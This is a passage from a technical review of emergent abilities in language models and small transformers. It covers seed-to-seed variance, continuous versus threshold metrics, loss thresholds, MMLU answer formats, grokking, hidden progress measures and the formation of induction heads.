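Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on two tasks, with 250 seeds per network size for counting and 200 for addition. In the counting task, the network receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and writes out the sequence from one to the other. In the addition task, it writes the digits of the sum in reverse order, with labels that mark which digits belong together. Both tasks test whether a network can handle longer examples than it saw in training. The counting networks trained on sequences of up to 30 numbers and were tested on sequences of 60, while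 the addition networks trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. The metric was exact match.

For addition, Zhao and colleagues varied the number of layers and, separately, the number of attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention layer. With too few of either, every run failed on the longer sums. Once a network had three layers, or two heads per layer, some runs scored very highly, though most stayed near the bottom. The researchers take this point to be the minimum capacity for the task. As networks grew further, the share of runs that scored above 20 per cent rose gradually, as did the average score of those runs. The most common score jumped only at the larger size where success became more likely than failure.

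This account therefore includes a real threshold, a minimum capacity below which no seed succeeds. The size at which a single-run curve jumps depends partly on luck, and someone who trains one run per size will usually overestimate the minimum capacity. How abrupt the real threshold is remains hard to judge, because layers and heads can only be added whole. Going from two layers to three increases depth by 50 per cent, and going from one head to two doubles the width.

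For counting, Zhao and colleagues also plotted a separate curve for each seed. Seed 93 had the highest breakthroughness and seed 205 the highest linearity, although the data and settings were the same. These are the extremes of 250 seeds, so they show the range of curves, not the typical one. Researchers often reuse one seed at every size, but this does not remove chance, because the same seed gives unrelated initial weights in networks of different sizes.

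In four-layer networks, average accuracy on counting fell as the layers became wider, then rose again. The average score of successful runs (those with at least 50 per cent accuracy) rose throughout, so the dip came from a fall in the share of runs that succeeded. For example, if that share drops from 80 to 50 per cent while the average score of successful runs rises from 80 to 90, and failing runs score zero, the overall average falls from 64 to 45.

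Random variation between training runs could also explain the U-shaped curves that Wei considers the best evidence for emergence. Larger models may be less likely to find the right solution but better at the task when they do. On some of those tasks, however, medium-sized models scored below chance. Runs that failed to learn would score at chance, so this explanation works only if some runs also learn something wrong.

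### Clusters under continuous scores

Exact match on a 40-digit sum can make smooth progress look like a jump, so Zhao and colleagues rescored the runs with continuous metrics. One metric takes the lowest probability a network gives to any correct token in each answer, then averages these values across answers. They used the lowest probability because errors are rare even in failing runs, and an average over all tokens would hide them. A network that had half learned the skill would get an intermediate score. On addition, the runs still formed two clusters. On counting, the failing runs were more spread out and formed a broad hump.

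The same thing happened with a grammar task, in which Zhao and colleagues trained networks with 80 seeds per setting to turn artificial English statements into questions. The correct rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A simpler rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" Every question in the training data fitted both rules, but the test questions fitted only the correct one. A network would therefore score 100 per cent if it followed the correct rule and zero if it followed the simpler one.

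In one experiment, 90 per cent of the statements in the training data favoured the correct rule. Networks with three layers scored around 70 per cent, because they applied neither rule consistently. Most networks with six layers scored 100 per cent, but some learned the wrong rule and scored zero. A researcher who trained one network of each size could have seen a gain of about 30 points or a loss of about 70. Runs that learn the wrong rule could also explain why some scores fall below chance.

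Another result from this task fits the theory less well. When Zhao and colleagues varied the training data instead of the network, the mean score jumped from near zero to about 80 per cent once a tenth of the statements favoured the correct rule. So the share of successful runs can also change abruptly, at least when the data change.

### A language model with a new top layer

Few researchers can afford to train dozens of large language models from scratch. Zhao and colleagues instead started from the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then continued training on mixtures of news text and practice questions for MMLU, in which the questions made up 5 per cent, 10 per cent or more than 20 per cent. They used 80 seeds for the smaller model and 20 per mixture for the larger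 one.

With 10 per cent, the runs fell into separate clusters on MMLU. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with the loss on the test questions. With 5 per cent, the loss also showed clusters among weak models that were not visible in accuracy. Hartigan's dip test, which checks whether a set of values has more than one peak, gave p below 0.001. However, the loss on the training text formed a single smooth peak across the 80 seeds, so it did not show that the runs differed in kind.

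This experiment only approximates separate pre-training. All the runs started with the same lower layers, which held most of what Qwen had already learned. The models mainly had to relearn how to turn that knowledge into an answer in the required format. Separately trained models might differ more, because the seed would affect every layer, or less, because they would have far more data to help them recover from a bad start. The experiment also varied the share of practice questions more than the size of the model, so it is weak evidence about scale.

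Short retraining generally gives erratic results. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) reports large differences between seeds when researchers adapt one trained model to a new task, especially with small datasets. In an example from *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), researchers trained the language model RoBERTa-large further on 2,000 examples. Most runs scored about 0.97, but about one in five fell below the required score, and several of those were near chance. The clusters in the Qwen experiment may also come from this instability, in which case they would be weak evidence about pre-training.

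### Why larger networks might be luckier

The theory has to explain why the share of successful runs rises with size. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, propose an explanation for parity tasks like those of Michaud and colleagues. Each neuron starts with random weights, and a few happen to start with weights that let them find the relevant bits with little data. A wider network has more neurons, so it is more likely to include one of these.

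If each neuron independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being lucky, and one lucky neuron is enough, networks with about 105, 360, 920 and 2,300 neurons will succeed 10, 30, 60 and 90 per cent of the time. Raising the success rate from 10 to 90 per cent takes a 22-fold increase in width, and that factor is nearly the same for any small chance per neuron. Edelman and colleagues trained 50 networks for each combination of width and dataset size, and found that more width could make up for less data.

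They also prove a limit on luck. Suppose the answer depends on k of n bits, and let C be the number of ways to choose k bits from n. For a network with r parameters that trains for T steps on m examples, the chance of learning the hardest parity is at most about

2rTm / C,

ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming worst-case noise in the training updates. Doubling the parameters, the steps or the examples therefore doubles the ceiling on the chance of success. The limit may not carry over to skills that, unlike parity, a network can learn bit by bit.

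### Many seeds of full pre-training

The most direct test is to pre-train the same language model many times. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) covers 50 runs of the Pythia models, ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy on common benchmarks was largely stable across seeds. The only outliers were two 410-million-parameter models whose loss had spiked during training.

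Training runs with similar average scores can still differ in particular skills. On individual questions, van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement between seeds, about 0.5 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the hardest benchmarks every model scored at chance level, so those tests could not separate successful runs from failures.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, 2026) tested Pythia models of the same five sizes for single skills, again with ten seeds each. In one test, the model had to complete the second copy of a string it had just seen. Some seeds of the smaller models never learned this, while all ten succeeded at 160 million and 410 million parameters. This is the closest match so far to the pattern Zhao and colleagues describe, and it comes from ordinary pre-training.

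The evidence is still limited, because the test used only one prompt, and ten seeds are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If the true rate were 74 per cent, all ten would succeed one time in 20. When Baherwani and colleagues tried several prompts, only seven of the ten largest models completed all of them.

They also found that the seed affects when a model learns a skill, and that larger models learn it earlier on average. Some of the failed runs might therefore have succeeded with more training. Zhao and colleagues stopped training their small networks once the networks had mastered the training examples. That may have been too early, because in grokking a network starts to generalise long after that point.

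Some sudden changes hardly depend on the random seed. One example is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict that the token that followed it will come next. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) compares three seeds in each of six training set-ups, and within each set-up the heads formed at nearly the same step for all three seeds. Chance probably matters most for skills near the limit of what a network can learn in the time available.

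Studies of larger models have found little variation between seeds, but mostly on benchmark scores well away from a threshold. For *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, changing only the initial weights. The standard deviation between seeds was about two percentage points or less on every benchmark. On MMLU the mean was 25.9 per cent, close to chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5. With so small a spread, no single model could have scored more than about 1.6 points above the rest, so none had made the jump.

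Madaan and colleagues then trained a 13-billion-parameter model for longer. Its MMLU score jumped after about 800 billion tokens, whether measured by accuracy or by a continuous metric. This was a single run, so it cannot show whether another seed would have jumped at the same point. Testing the theory would require training several seeds past that point.

In their tests, the 7-billion-parameter models scored 37.5 per cent on MMLU when they chose between the texts of the answers instead of the letters A to D. This suggests that the models had some of the knowledge but could not use the standard format. Zhao and colleagues likewise attribute the jump on MMLU to learning the format. This shared skill could explain why questions on many subjects become answerable at about the same scale.

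Other comparisons have the same gap. Allen-Zhu (2025) reports in *Physics of Language Models* that chance alone can shift benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 per cent in models with 1.3 billion parameters, but all of those models did no better than guessing on the simplest two-step reasoning problems. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) gives averages of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model, but an average over many tasks can hide a failure on one task.

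A training run can also fail as a whole rather than miss a single skill. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), three of eight language models ended with a loss between 3.07 and 3.68, compared with 2.94 to 2.98 for the other five. A developer would notice such a failure in the ordinary loss curve.

### What the other views would have to concede

If Zhao and colleagues are right, an ability's threshold of scale cannot be read off a curve with only one training run per size. Small models that seem to lack the ability may just learn it rarely. The minimum capacity needed to learn it would still be a true threshold. Some unpredictability would be unavoidable, because someone who knew that 60 per cent of runs succeed at a given size still could not predict whether the next one would.

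Two training runs of the same size can differ sharply even in their loss, so Schaeffer and colleagues would have to accept that a better metric cannot always remove a jump. They could still say that the probability of success across many runs changes smoothly with scale, but not that the ability of any one model does. Chance does not replace their explanation of GPT-3's arithmetic, where changing the metric removed the jump without any new training runs.

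The quantization model of Michaud and colleagues needs the least revision, since it already treats each unit as either learned or not learned. It would have to allow two networks of the same size to learn different units, so that networks learn more useful units first only on average. It could also explain why the training loss barely differs between seeds, since missing one unit out of thousands hardly changes the loss.

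## Do jumps remain under continuous metrics?

Schaeffer and colleagues made the jump in GPT-3's arithmetic disappear by changing the metric. That alone doesn't settle whether the models improve gradually, because transforming the scores can flatten any steep rise or steepen any smooth one, and neither curve is truer than the other. For example, if the chance of a right answer goes from 2 to 50 to 98 per cent over two tenfold increases in scale, most people would call that a jump. But the log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) go from about −4 to 0 to 4, rising by the same amount with each tenfold increase. Conversely, scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 rise evenly, but their tenth powers are about 0.0000001, 0.0001, 0.006, 0.11 and 1.

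### What a change of units cannot do

If a score is constant over a range of scales, any function of that score is also constant there, so transforming the score cannot remove an onset. A different metric might still remove it if that metric uses information the original score omits. Loss, for example, uses information that accuracy omits.

A kink, where the slope changes suddenly, also remains under most smooth changes of units. One exception is squaring a score, which smooths out a kink at zero because it shrinks tiny numbers to almost nothing. A kink in the loss is especially informative, since training reduces the loss directly and the average loss usually falls along a regular curve. With only a few models, though, a kink is hard to tell from a gentle bend.

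Changing the units does not affect timing either, so if several measures of a network all change at the same training step, the choice of axis cannot explain the coincidence. But the coincidence means little unless the measures are unrelated. Accuracy, loss and the Brier score, for example, tend to move together because they are all computed from the same probabilities.

Separate clusters of training runs, like those Zhao and colleagues found under continuous scores, are good evidence of a jump if the gap between them is empty, because it stays empty in any units. Two peaks with some runs in between are weaker evidence, because a change of units can produce them from a single cluster. For example, if the log-odds of success across many runs follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 5, about a third of the runs have a success probability below 0.1, a third are above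 0.9, and the rest are spread thinly between.

### BIG-Bench rescored by loss

On the six BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues rescored, the loss was already falling while accuracy stayed at chance, but it did not always fall smoothly. On the three tasks where the model writes out its answer (modified arithmetic, unscrambling words, and converting between ordinary spelling and the phonetic alphabet), the loss began to fall faster at about the scale where the error rate started to drop. Wei and colleagues call this bend an "elbow". In a later blog post, Wei describes the loss on modified arithmetic as slightly smoother than the original score, but points to a large kink on the phonetic task that breaks the earlier trend.

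A change of units cannot explain away this kind of evidence, but the evidence here comes from very few models. Only two LaMDA models, with 69 and 137 billion parameters, are larger than those that scored near chance, and both trained on more text. The models with 2 to 29 billion parameters each trained on between 132 and 137 billion tokens, the 69-billion model on 292 billion, and the 137-billion model on 674 billion. The amount of training text therefore starts to increase at about the model size where the curves bend. Plotting scores against training compute accounts for the extra text, but assumes that compute used on more text helps a task as much as compute used on a larger network.

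The other three tasks are multiple-choice, and their falling loss may not reflect knowledge of the answers. Wei and colleagues found that the log-probabilities of the right and wrong options rose together, because larger models gave less extreme probabilities. Loss, like the Brier score, can improve just because a model guesses less confidently. On a two-option test, a model that gives a probability of 0.99 to an option picked at random has an average loss of 2.31, while one that gives each option 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. The log-probabilities of right and wrong options eventually separated, at around the scale where accuracy rose.

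A similar doubt applies to the written answers. A model can lower its loss on phonetic transcriptions by learning which symbols they use, before it can transcribe a single word. A continuous metric can therefore reflect progress on something other than the task, even though it can also show progress that a threshold metric hides.

### A threshold in the loss

Du and colleagues avoid some of these problems by training all their models on the same mixture of text, four parts English to one part Chinese. They used 3 trillion tokens for the models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters and 2.5 trillion for the one with 32 billion. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, tested the copies on 12 datasets, and plotted the scores against the training loss.

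| Type of task | English dataset | Chinese dataset | Score as the loss fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | TriviaQA | NLPCC-KBQA | Rose from the start |
| Choosing a likely continuation | HellaSwag | ClozeT | Rose from the start |
| Reading comprehension | RACE | C3 | Rose from the start |
| Finding what a pronoun refers to | WinoGrande | CLUEWSC | Rose from the start |
| Exam questions | MMLU | C-Eval | At chance until a loss of about 2.2 |
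| Maths word problems | GSM8K | GSM8K-Chinese | At chance until a loss of about 2.2 |

Models with equal loss performed alike on all 12 datasets. When Du and colleagues plotted the same scores against training compute, the models followed different curves on most tasks. Loss therefore predicts performance better than compute does, at least when the training text stays the same.

A model tested halfway through a run differs from one whose training was meant to end there, because developers usually shrink the size of the parameter adjustments towards the end of a run. To check whether this mattered, Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each to the end of its own schedule, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and 33 to 500 billion tokens. Their scores largely followed common curves too. On the four hardest datasets, all 28 stayed close to chance and only the three long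 runs crossed the threshold, so the smaller models provide evidence for the flat part of the curve but not for the rise.

Du and colleagues also found that loss predicted scores on easier tasks in LLaMA and Pythia. They could not use either family to test the threshold, because the largest Pythia model does no better than chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and Meta did not release LLaMA's intermediate versions. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite later work that extends the link between loss and ability to changes in architecture and even in how text is split into tokens, as long as the training data stay the same. They also conclude that a careful choice of metric reduces irregular scaling but does not eliminate it.

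To test whether the threshold was an artefact of using accuracy, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The average probability of the correct choice improved only once the loss fell below the same threshold. The Brier score improved both before and after the loss crossed it.

Du and colleagues explain the early improvement as they did for LaMDA. Each of the four letters is correct equally often on these tests, so a model can lower its Brier score to 0.75 just by guessing more evenly. The measured scores did not fall below 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. The average probability of the correct choice is a better metric for finding an onset, because it is exactly 0.25 for any model that ignores the question, however uneven its guesses.

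These results show that the flat stretch can remain under a continuous metric, but they do not show a discontinuity. After the threshold, the scores climb gradually as the loss falls. They would look even more gradual plotted against training steps, because each further reduction in loss takes more steps than the last.

Du and colleagues define an emergent ability accordingly. Performance above chance is zero while the loss L is above a threshold η, and equals some function f(L) once L is below it, where f rises as L falls. If the loss follows the scaling law L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where N is the number of parameters and the amount of data is fixed, the ability appears at

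N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α).

This formula converts a loss threshold η into a threshold in model size, but a small error in η can change the result greatly. With a floor L∞ of 1.7 and an α of 0.3, for example, lowering η from 2.2 to 2.1 doubles the required number of parameters.

Du and colleagues find it surprising that four datasets share a threshold near 2.2. The match is less surprising given that GSM8K-Chinese is a translation of GSM8K, so their thresholds are hardly independent. Du and colleagues also did not rescore the maths problems with a continuous metric. Those problems require several correct steps and a correct final answer, so exact-match scoring could still be delaying the rise there. The evidence that a threshold remains under continuous scoring therefore comes only from the two exam datasets.

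### Knowledge or answer format

A model's exam score can stay at chance because the model doesn't know the answers, or because it knows some of them but can't give them in the required form. In the standard format for MMLU, the prompt lists four options and the model must give the letter of the right one, so it has to connect each letter to the text beside it. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each option.

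Madaan and colleagues used both formats on their ten 7-billion-parameter models. The last two columns below give the rank correlation between a model's score and how much it had been trained. A value of 1 means the score rose at every check, and 0 means there was no trend.

| Format | Accuracy after 210 billion tokens | Average probability of correct answer | Trend in accuracy | Trend in probability |
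|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 25.9% | 0.251 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Cloze | 37.5% | 0.270 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The models improved steadily throughout training, but the letter format showed almost none of this improvement even under a continuous metric, so the scoring rule was not hiding it. A continuous metric measures only the probabilities a model gives to the answers on offer, and these models gave the letters nearly equal probabilities on average, however much they had improved.

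Madaan and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model past the jump at about 800 billion tokens, and its score in the letter format overtook its cloze score. Fully trained large models usually do better with letters, probably because they can compare the options directly. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scores 78.7 per cent with letters and 60.6 per cent in the cloze format. Across 70 models the two scores correlate at 0.92, so the cloze format seems to measure much of the same knowledge. The jump in MMLU is then largely the point where a model learns to use the letters.

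Other comparisons fit this account. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) reports that most models score higher on MMLU in the standard format than in the cloze format. The two exceptions, the first LLaMA and Falcon, both have 7 billion parameters. The paper also cites a finding that adding multiple-choice questions to the training data raises MMLU scores significantly but does not improve results on tasks in other formats. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) reports MMLU scores from 32 to 58 per cent when models answer by letter, but only from 34 to 43 per cent in the corresponding cloze tests. Much of the spread in standard scores may therefore come from differences in how well models handle the format.

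A more direct test is to teach every model the format and see whether the jump remains. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) gave the models they compared the same task-relevant training before testing them. Without this training, newer models seemed to use compute better than older ones, and high accuracy on MMLU seemed to be emergent. After the training, old and new models followed the same scaling law, and accuracy began to rise at a much smaller scale. Instances of emergence largely vanished, including some that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say the choice of metric cannot explain. However, the training may teach models some of the material as well as the format. It also moves the onset to smaller models without showing that the smallest can do the task.

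The idea that a test can demand more than the ability it is meant to measure comes from developmental psychology. For example, a child may understand a word long before saying it. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, asked whether such extra demands harm small models more than large ones. They tested 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on four abilities, using a more demanding and a less demanding test for each ability.

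For grammar, the less demanding method checks whether a model gives a higher probability to "Rachelle had bought that chair" than to the same sentence with "chairs". In the more demanding method, the model is given both sentences and must answer 1 or 2 to indicate which is more grammatical, much as it must answer with a letter in MMLU. The Pythia and OLMo models did not score appreciably above chance with the more demanding method, but they generally scored higher with the less demanding one.

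The gap between the two methods was significantly smaller in larger models for three of the four abilities, but not for a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. The gap also narrowed during training in both tests that Hu and Frank ran on successive versions of one OLMo model. They measured the gap in log-odds, except for word prediction, where they compared log-probabilities. Log-odds guard against a false result near the top of the scale. If a small model scores 60 and 80 per cent by the two methods and a large one scores 90 and 97, the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 7, but in log-odds it grows from 0.98 to 1.28.

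Hu and Frank did not test MMLU, and the format does not explain every result in Du and colleagues' experiment. GSM8K has no answer options, yet it had a threshold in about the same place. Du and colleagues describe RACE, a multiple-choice exam with solved examples in the prompt, as similar in format to MMLU, but scores on RACE rose from the start. They attribute the difference to difficulty, since RACE supplies an article that contains the answer, while MMLU draws on a wide range of specialist knowledge. If a model can already use the format on RACE, something else must hold it back on MMLU. Testing the same saved models on MMLU in the cloze format would show how much of the threshold at 2.2 is due to lack of knowledge.

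### Several measures at once

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, looked for a change that appears in several continuous measures at once. They trained a network with 3.6 million parameters to predict the next character in about 1.1 million characters of Shakespeare. They ran the training with five seeds for 600 epochs (passes through the data) each, and generated 30,000 characters at each checkpoint. A generated word counted as correct if it occurred in the Shakespeare text.

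The loss fell smoothly, but the generated text seemed to reorganize between epochs 230 and 250. The average length of correct words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different incorrect words peaked and then fell sharply. Hong and Hong also counted the correct and incorrect words in each 21-word window of text and compared the counts with a Poisson distribution, which describes rare, independent events and has a variance equal to its mean. For correct words, the ratio of variance to mean started near 1 and ended below it. For incorrect words, the ratio moved the opposite way. The counts also departed most sharply from the Poisson distribution over the same epochs.

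All five seeds showed the pattern, so it is unlikely to be luck. The horizontal axis was linear, so a logarithmic scale did not produce the change. But the measures are much less independent than Hong and Hong suggest. Every word in a window is either correct or incorrect, so the two counts always add up to 21 and have the same variance. If a share q of the words is correct and the words are independent of one another, the ratio of variance to mean is 1 − q for correct words and q for incorrect ones. As q rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio for correct words falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and the ratio for incorrect words rises from 0.1 to 0.9. The exchange Hong and Hong interpret as a reorganization would therefore occur even if the network simply produced more correct words, however gradually. This arithmetic does not explain the brief reversal they report near epoch 240.

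The way they generated the text is a bigger problem. By default they used greedy decoding, a threshold rule that always outputs the character with the highest predicted probability. In one of their examples, the count of the word "you" rose sharply as the fragments "y" and "yo" declined. If the probability of "u" after "yo" rises gradually from 0.45 to 0.55 while the probability of a space falls from 0.50 to 0.40, every "yo" in that context turns into "you" at once. Average word length and vocabulary are continuous measures, but because they are calculated from text that has already passed through a threshold, they can jump even when the network's probabilities change smoothly.

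The changes were also more spread out than the figure of 20 epochs suggests. The number of different correct words grew fastest between epochs 250 and 400, and common words such as "the" and "and" became established only around epoch 350. Hong and Hong acknowledge that they tested one network size and one dataset, and that other ways of generating text might shift the apparent transition. Recording the probability of "u" after "yo" at every checkpoint would show whether the network itself changed abruptly.

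## Is there gradual progress before a sudden change in training?

Each training step changes a network's weights only slightly, so when an ability appears suddenly partway through a run, something inside the network may have been building up long before any score changed. Researchers have looked for this build-up mostly in small networks, where they can work out what the trained network computes.

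### Generalizing long after memorizing

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters to divide numbers modulo 97, using half of the 9,312 possible equations. They presented each number as an unrelated symbol, so the inputs did not indicate that 5 comes after 4. The network fitted the training equations in under 1,000 steps but needed close to a million to get nearly all the others right, which is the long delay that Steinhardt describes.

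A threshold metric cannot have caused this delay, because the loss on the unseen equations did not improve steadily either. It rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000, then began to fall.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of data. On another task, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that when the network trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the equations, each one-point reduction in that percentage increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 per cent, so going from 30 to 25 per cent would make it five to eight times as long. With larger training sets, performance on new equations follows performance on the training set much more closely. For the division run, they also switched off weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step, to emphasize how late generalization can begin.

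### How a network learned to add on a clock

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network was doing. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorized these pairs early and generalized after roughly 10,000 epochs.

The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. Identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y then give the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. For each possible answer c, the network computes

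cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. A single frequency separates the answers poorly. At k = 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and if they count equally, the same wrong answer scores only 1.4 out of 5.

Removing any one of these frequencies from the output made the loss much worse, while removing everything else cut it by 70 per cent. Nanda and colleagues turned these two operations into progress measures, quantities that track how far a mechanism has developed:

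- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output. It falls as the addition mechanism becomes able to produce right answers unaided.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when the five frequencies are missing. Memorized answers are spread over many frequencies and mostly survive, so this loss rises as the network comes to rely on the addition mechanism.

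| Stage | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Begins to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The mechanism thus grew for about 8,000 epochs while the training and test losses stayed flat. During cleanup, weight decay removed the memorized answers, which needed larger weights than the mechanism. Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is a gradual strengthening of the mechanism followed by the removal of memorization, not a sudden shift.

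The change they measured was less gradual than they concluded. The sum of the squared weights fell gradually during circuit formation but sharply during cleanup, and the restricted loss curve bent when the test loss began to drop. So some of the internal change sped up at the same time as the behaviour changed.

Memorization does not explain all of the suddenness either. Nanda and colleagues trained networks on enough data to eliminate the gap between training and test loss, yet both losses still dropped sharply partway through training. The role of weight decay is also unsettled. Their networks never generalized without it or some other form of regularization, whereas the division network of Power and colleagues generalized without weight decay, given a million steps.

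The idea that two mechanisms compete nevertheless led Varma and colleagues to predict two new effects, which they then observed, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In ungrokking, a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing. In semi-grokking, the network generalizes late and only partly.

### Hidden progress without memorization

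In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) gave the network new examples at every step, so it could not succeed by memorizing. The task was sparse parity, a single parity problem of the kind that Michaud and colleagues later combined. The network had to find which few of many random bits determine the answer. Loss and error stayed flat for a long time and then dropped.

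Two results suggest that training does not find the right bits by random search. If it did, some runs would succeed almost at once, but none did in a million trials. The time to success also depended mainly on the initial weights and hardly at all on which examples the network saw.

Barak and colleagues show that, from the start, training pushes the weights on the relevant bits slightly harder than the others. With 51 bits, four of them relevant, and a single unit whose weights all start equal, their formulas give an average push of about 0.0011 on each relevant weight and 0.00007 on each irrelevant one. The push varies by about 0.7 from one example to the next, so the difference stands out only after several hundred thousand examples.

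This theory suggested a progress measure, the largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value. This measure grew while the loss was flat, and it distinguished these runs from runs in which the answers were pure noise.

Such progress is continuous but need not be steady. In a simplified network that Barak and colleagues analyse, each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. With three relevant bits and equal starting weights of 1, this gives

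dw/dt = w², so w = 1/(1 − t).

The weight takes half the available time to double and 90 per cent of that time to grow tenfold, and most of its growth comes at the very end. When there are many bits, this network provably spends nearly all of its training time with an error of at least 49 per cent. The suddenness is partly in the weights themselves, because each one grows faster as the others grow.

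*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (Naidu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for hidden progress on ten textbook problems, such as adding binary numbers and exploring a graph. On six of them, the loss stayed nearly flat or fell slowly as training compute increased, and then dropped quickly. The researchers trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read intermediate results from the network's activations. For addition, the probes could detect the carries for early digits before the loss dropped. Erasing the carries from networks that had learned to add 16-bit numbers raised the loss from under a billionth to 0.03, while erasing a random direction had almost no effect.

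That test shows that a finished network uses carries, but it doesn't show that learning them early caused the drop. Many of the early features also became harder to detect afterwards, so the finished network may represent them differently.

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, intervened in training to test cause and effect. Their network received 16 numbers and had to add each neighbouring pair modulo 17, which requires attention to the right two positions for each sum. The share of attention on those positions rose markedly between steps 50 and 150, while the loss barely moved. Multiplying that attention by ten from the start made the network learn sooner, and multiplying it by 0.5 or 0.2 made it learn later. Starting with a trained network's attention weights and embeddings removed the plateau, but starting with its later processing layers did not, so learning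 which positions to attend to was the main bottleneck.

### Does grokking happen in language models?

Grokking needs a small training set repeated many times, whereas language models usually train on enormous amounts of text and see each piece about once. *Omnigrok* by Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) describes grokking on images, language and molecules, and a way to eliminate it on arithmetic. But *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that grokking on data other than arithmetic depends on making the initial weights much larger than usual, and that attempts to observe standard grokking in realistic settings have failed.

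Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, report a weaker version of grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They examined ten copies of the model saved at equal intervals during pre-training. They treated a passage of training text as memorized once the model's loss on it was low and stable, and paired groups of such passages with similar benchmark questions. In the pairs they show, accuracy on the questions rose well after the loss on the passages had levelled off. The delays differed between groups, and the model as a whole did not begin to generalize at any single moment.

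Their grouping method may have produced much of this pattern. They sorted benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model consistently answered them correctly, so accuracy in each group has to rise by that checkpoint. They also focused on text that the model had memorized early, which leaves more room for a delay. "Memorized" has an unusual meaning here, since a model trained on each text once can have a low loss on a passage it has not yet seen.

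Their other finding depends less on the pairing. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of the many small networks in each layer. Li and colleagues found that the routes taken by different passages became more alike even after the loss on those passages had stopped falling, so the loss did not reveal this change inside a large model. They report that measures of these routes correlate strongly with benchmark scores, but two quantities that both change throughout training often correlate, and ten checkpoints are too few to distinguish a real link from a common trend.

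Gopalani and Hu also found two signs of the plateau early in the pre-training of Pythia and OLMo. The models repeated tokens, and their internal representations of different tokens became nearly parallel. An observer cannot tell from either sign which ability a model will gain next.

### Induction heads

Language models undergo at least one sudden change during training that researchers can trace to a mechanism. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers as they trained and found that induction heads, which continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, form abruptly.

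The mechanism needs two attention heads in different layers. The first, a previous-token head, records at each position which token came before it. The second, the induction head, attends to a position whose record matches the current token and raises the probability of the token at that position. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, the name "Dursleys" is split into separate tokens and appears several times, and a model becomes much better at completing it once it has induction heads. It gets worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because every earlier "Mrs" was followed by "Dursley".

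Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th, which covers more than the ability to pick up a task from examples. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it grew to roughly 0.4 and then stayed there. At that difference, the model gave the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the 50th, on average. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve showed a visible bump, the only place where it briefly became steeper.

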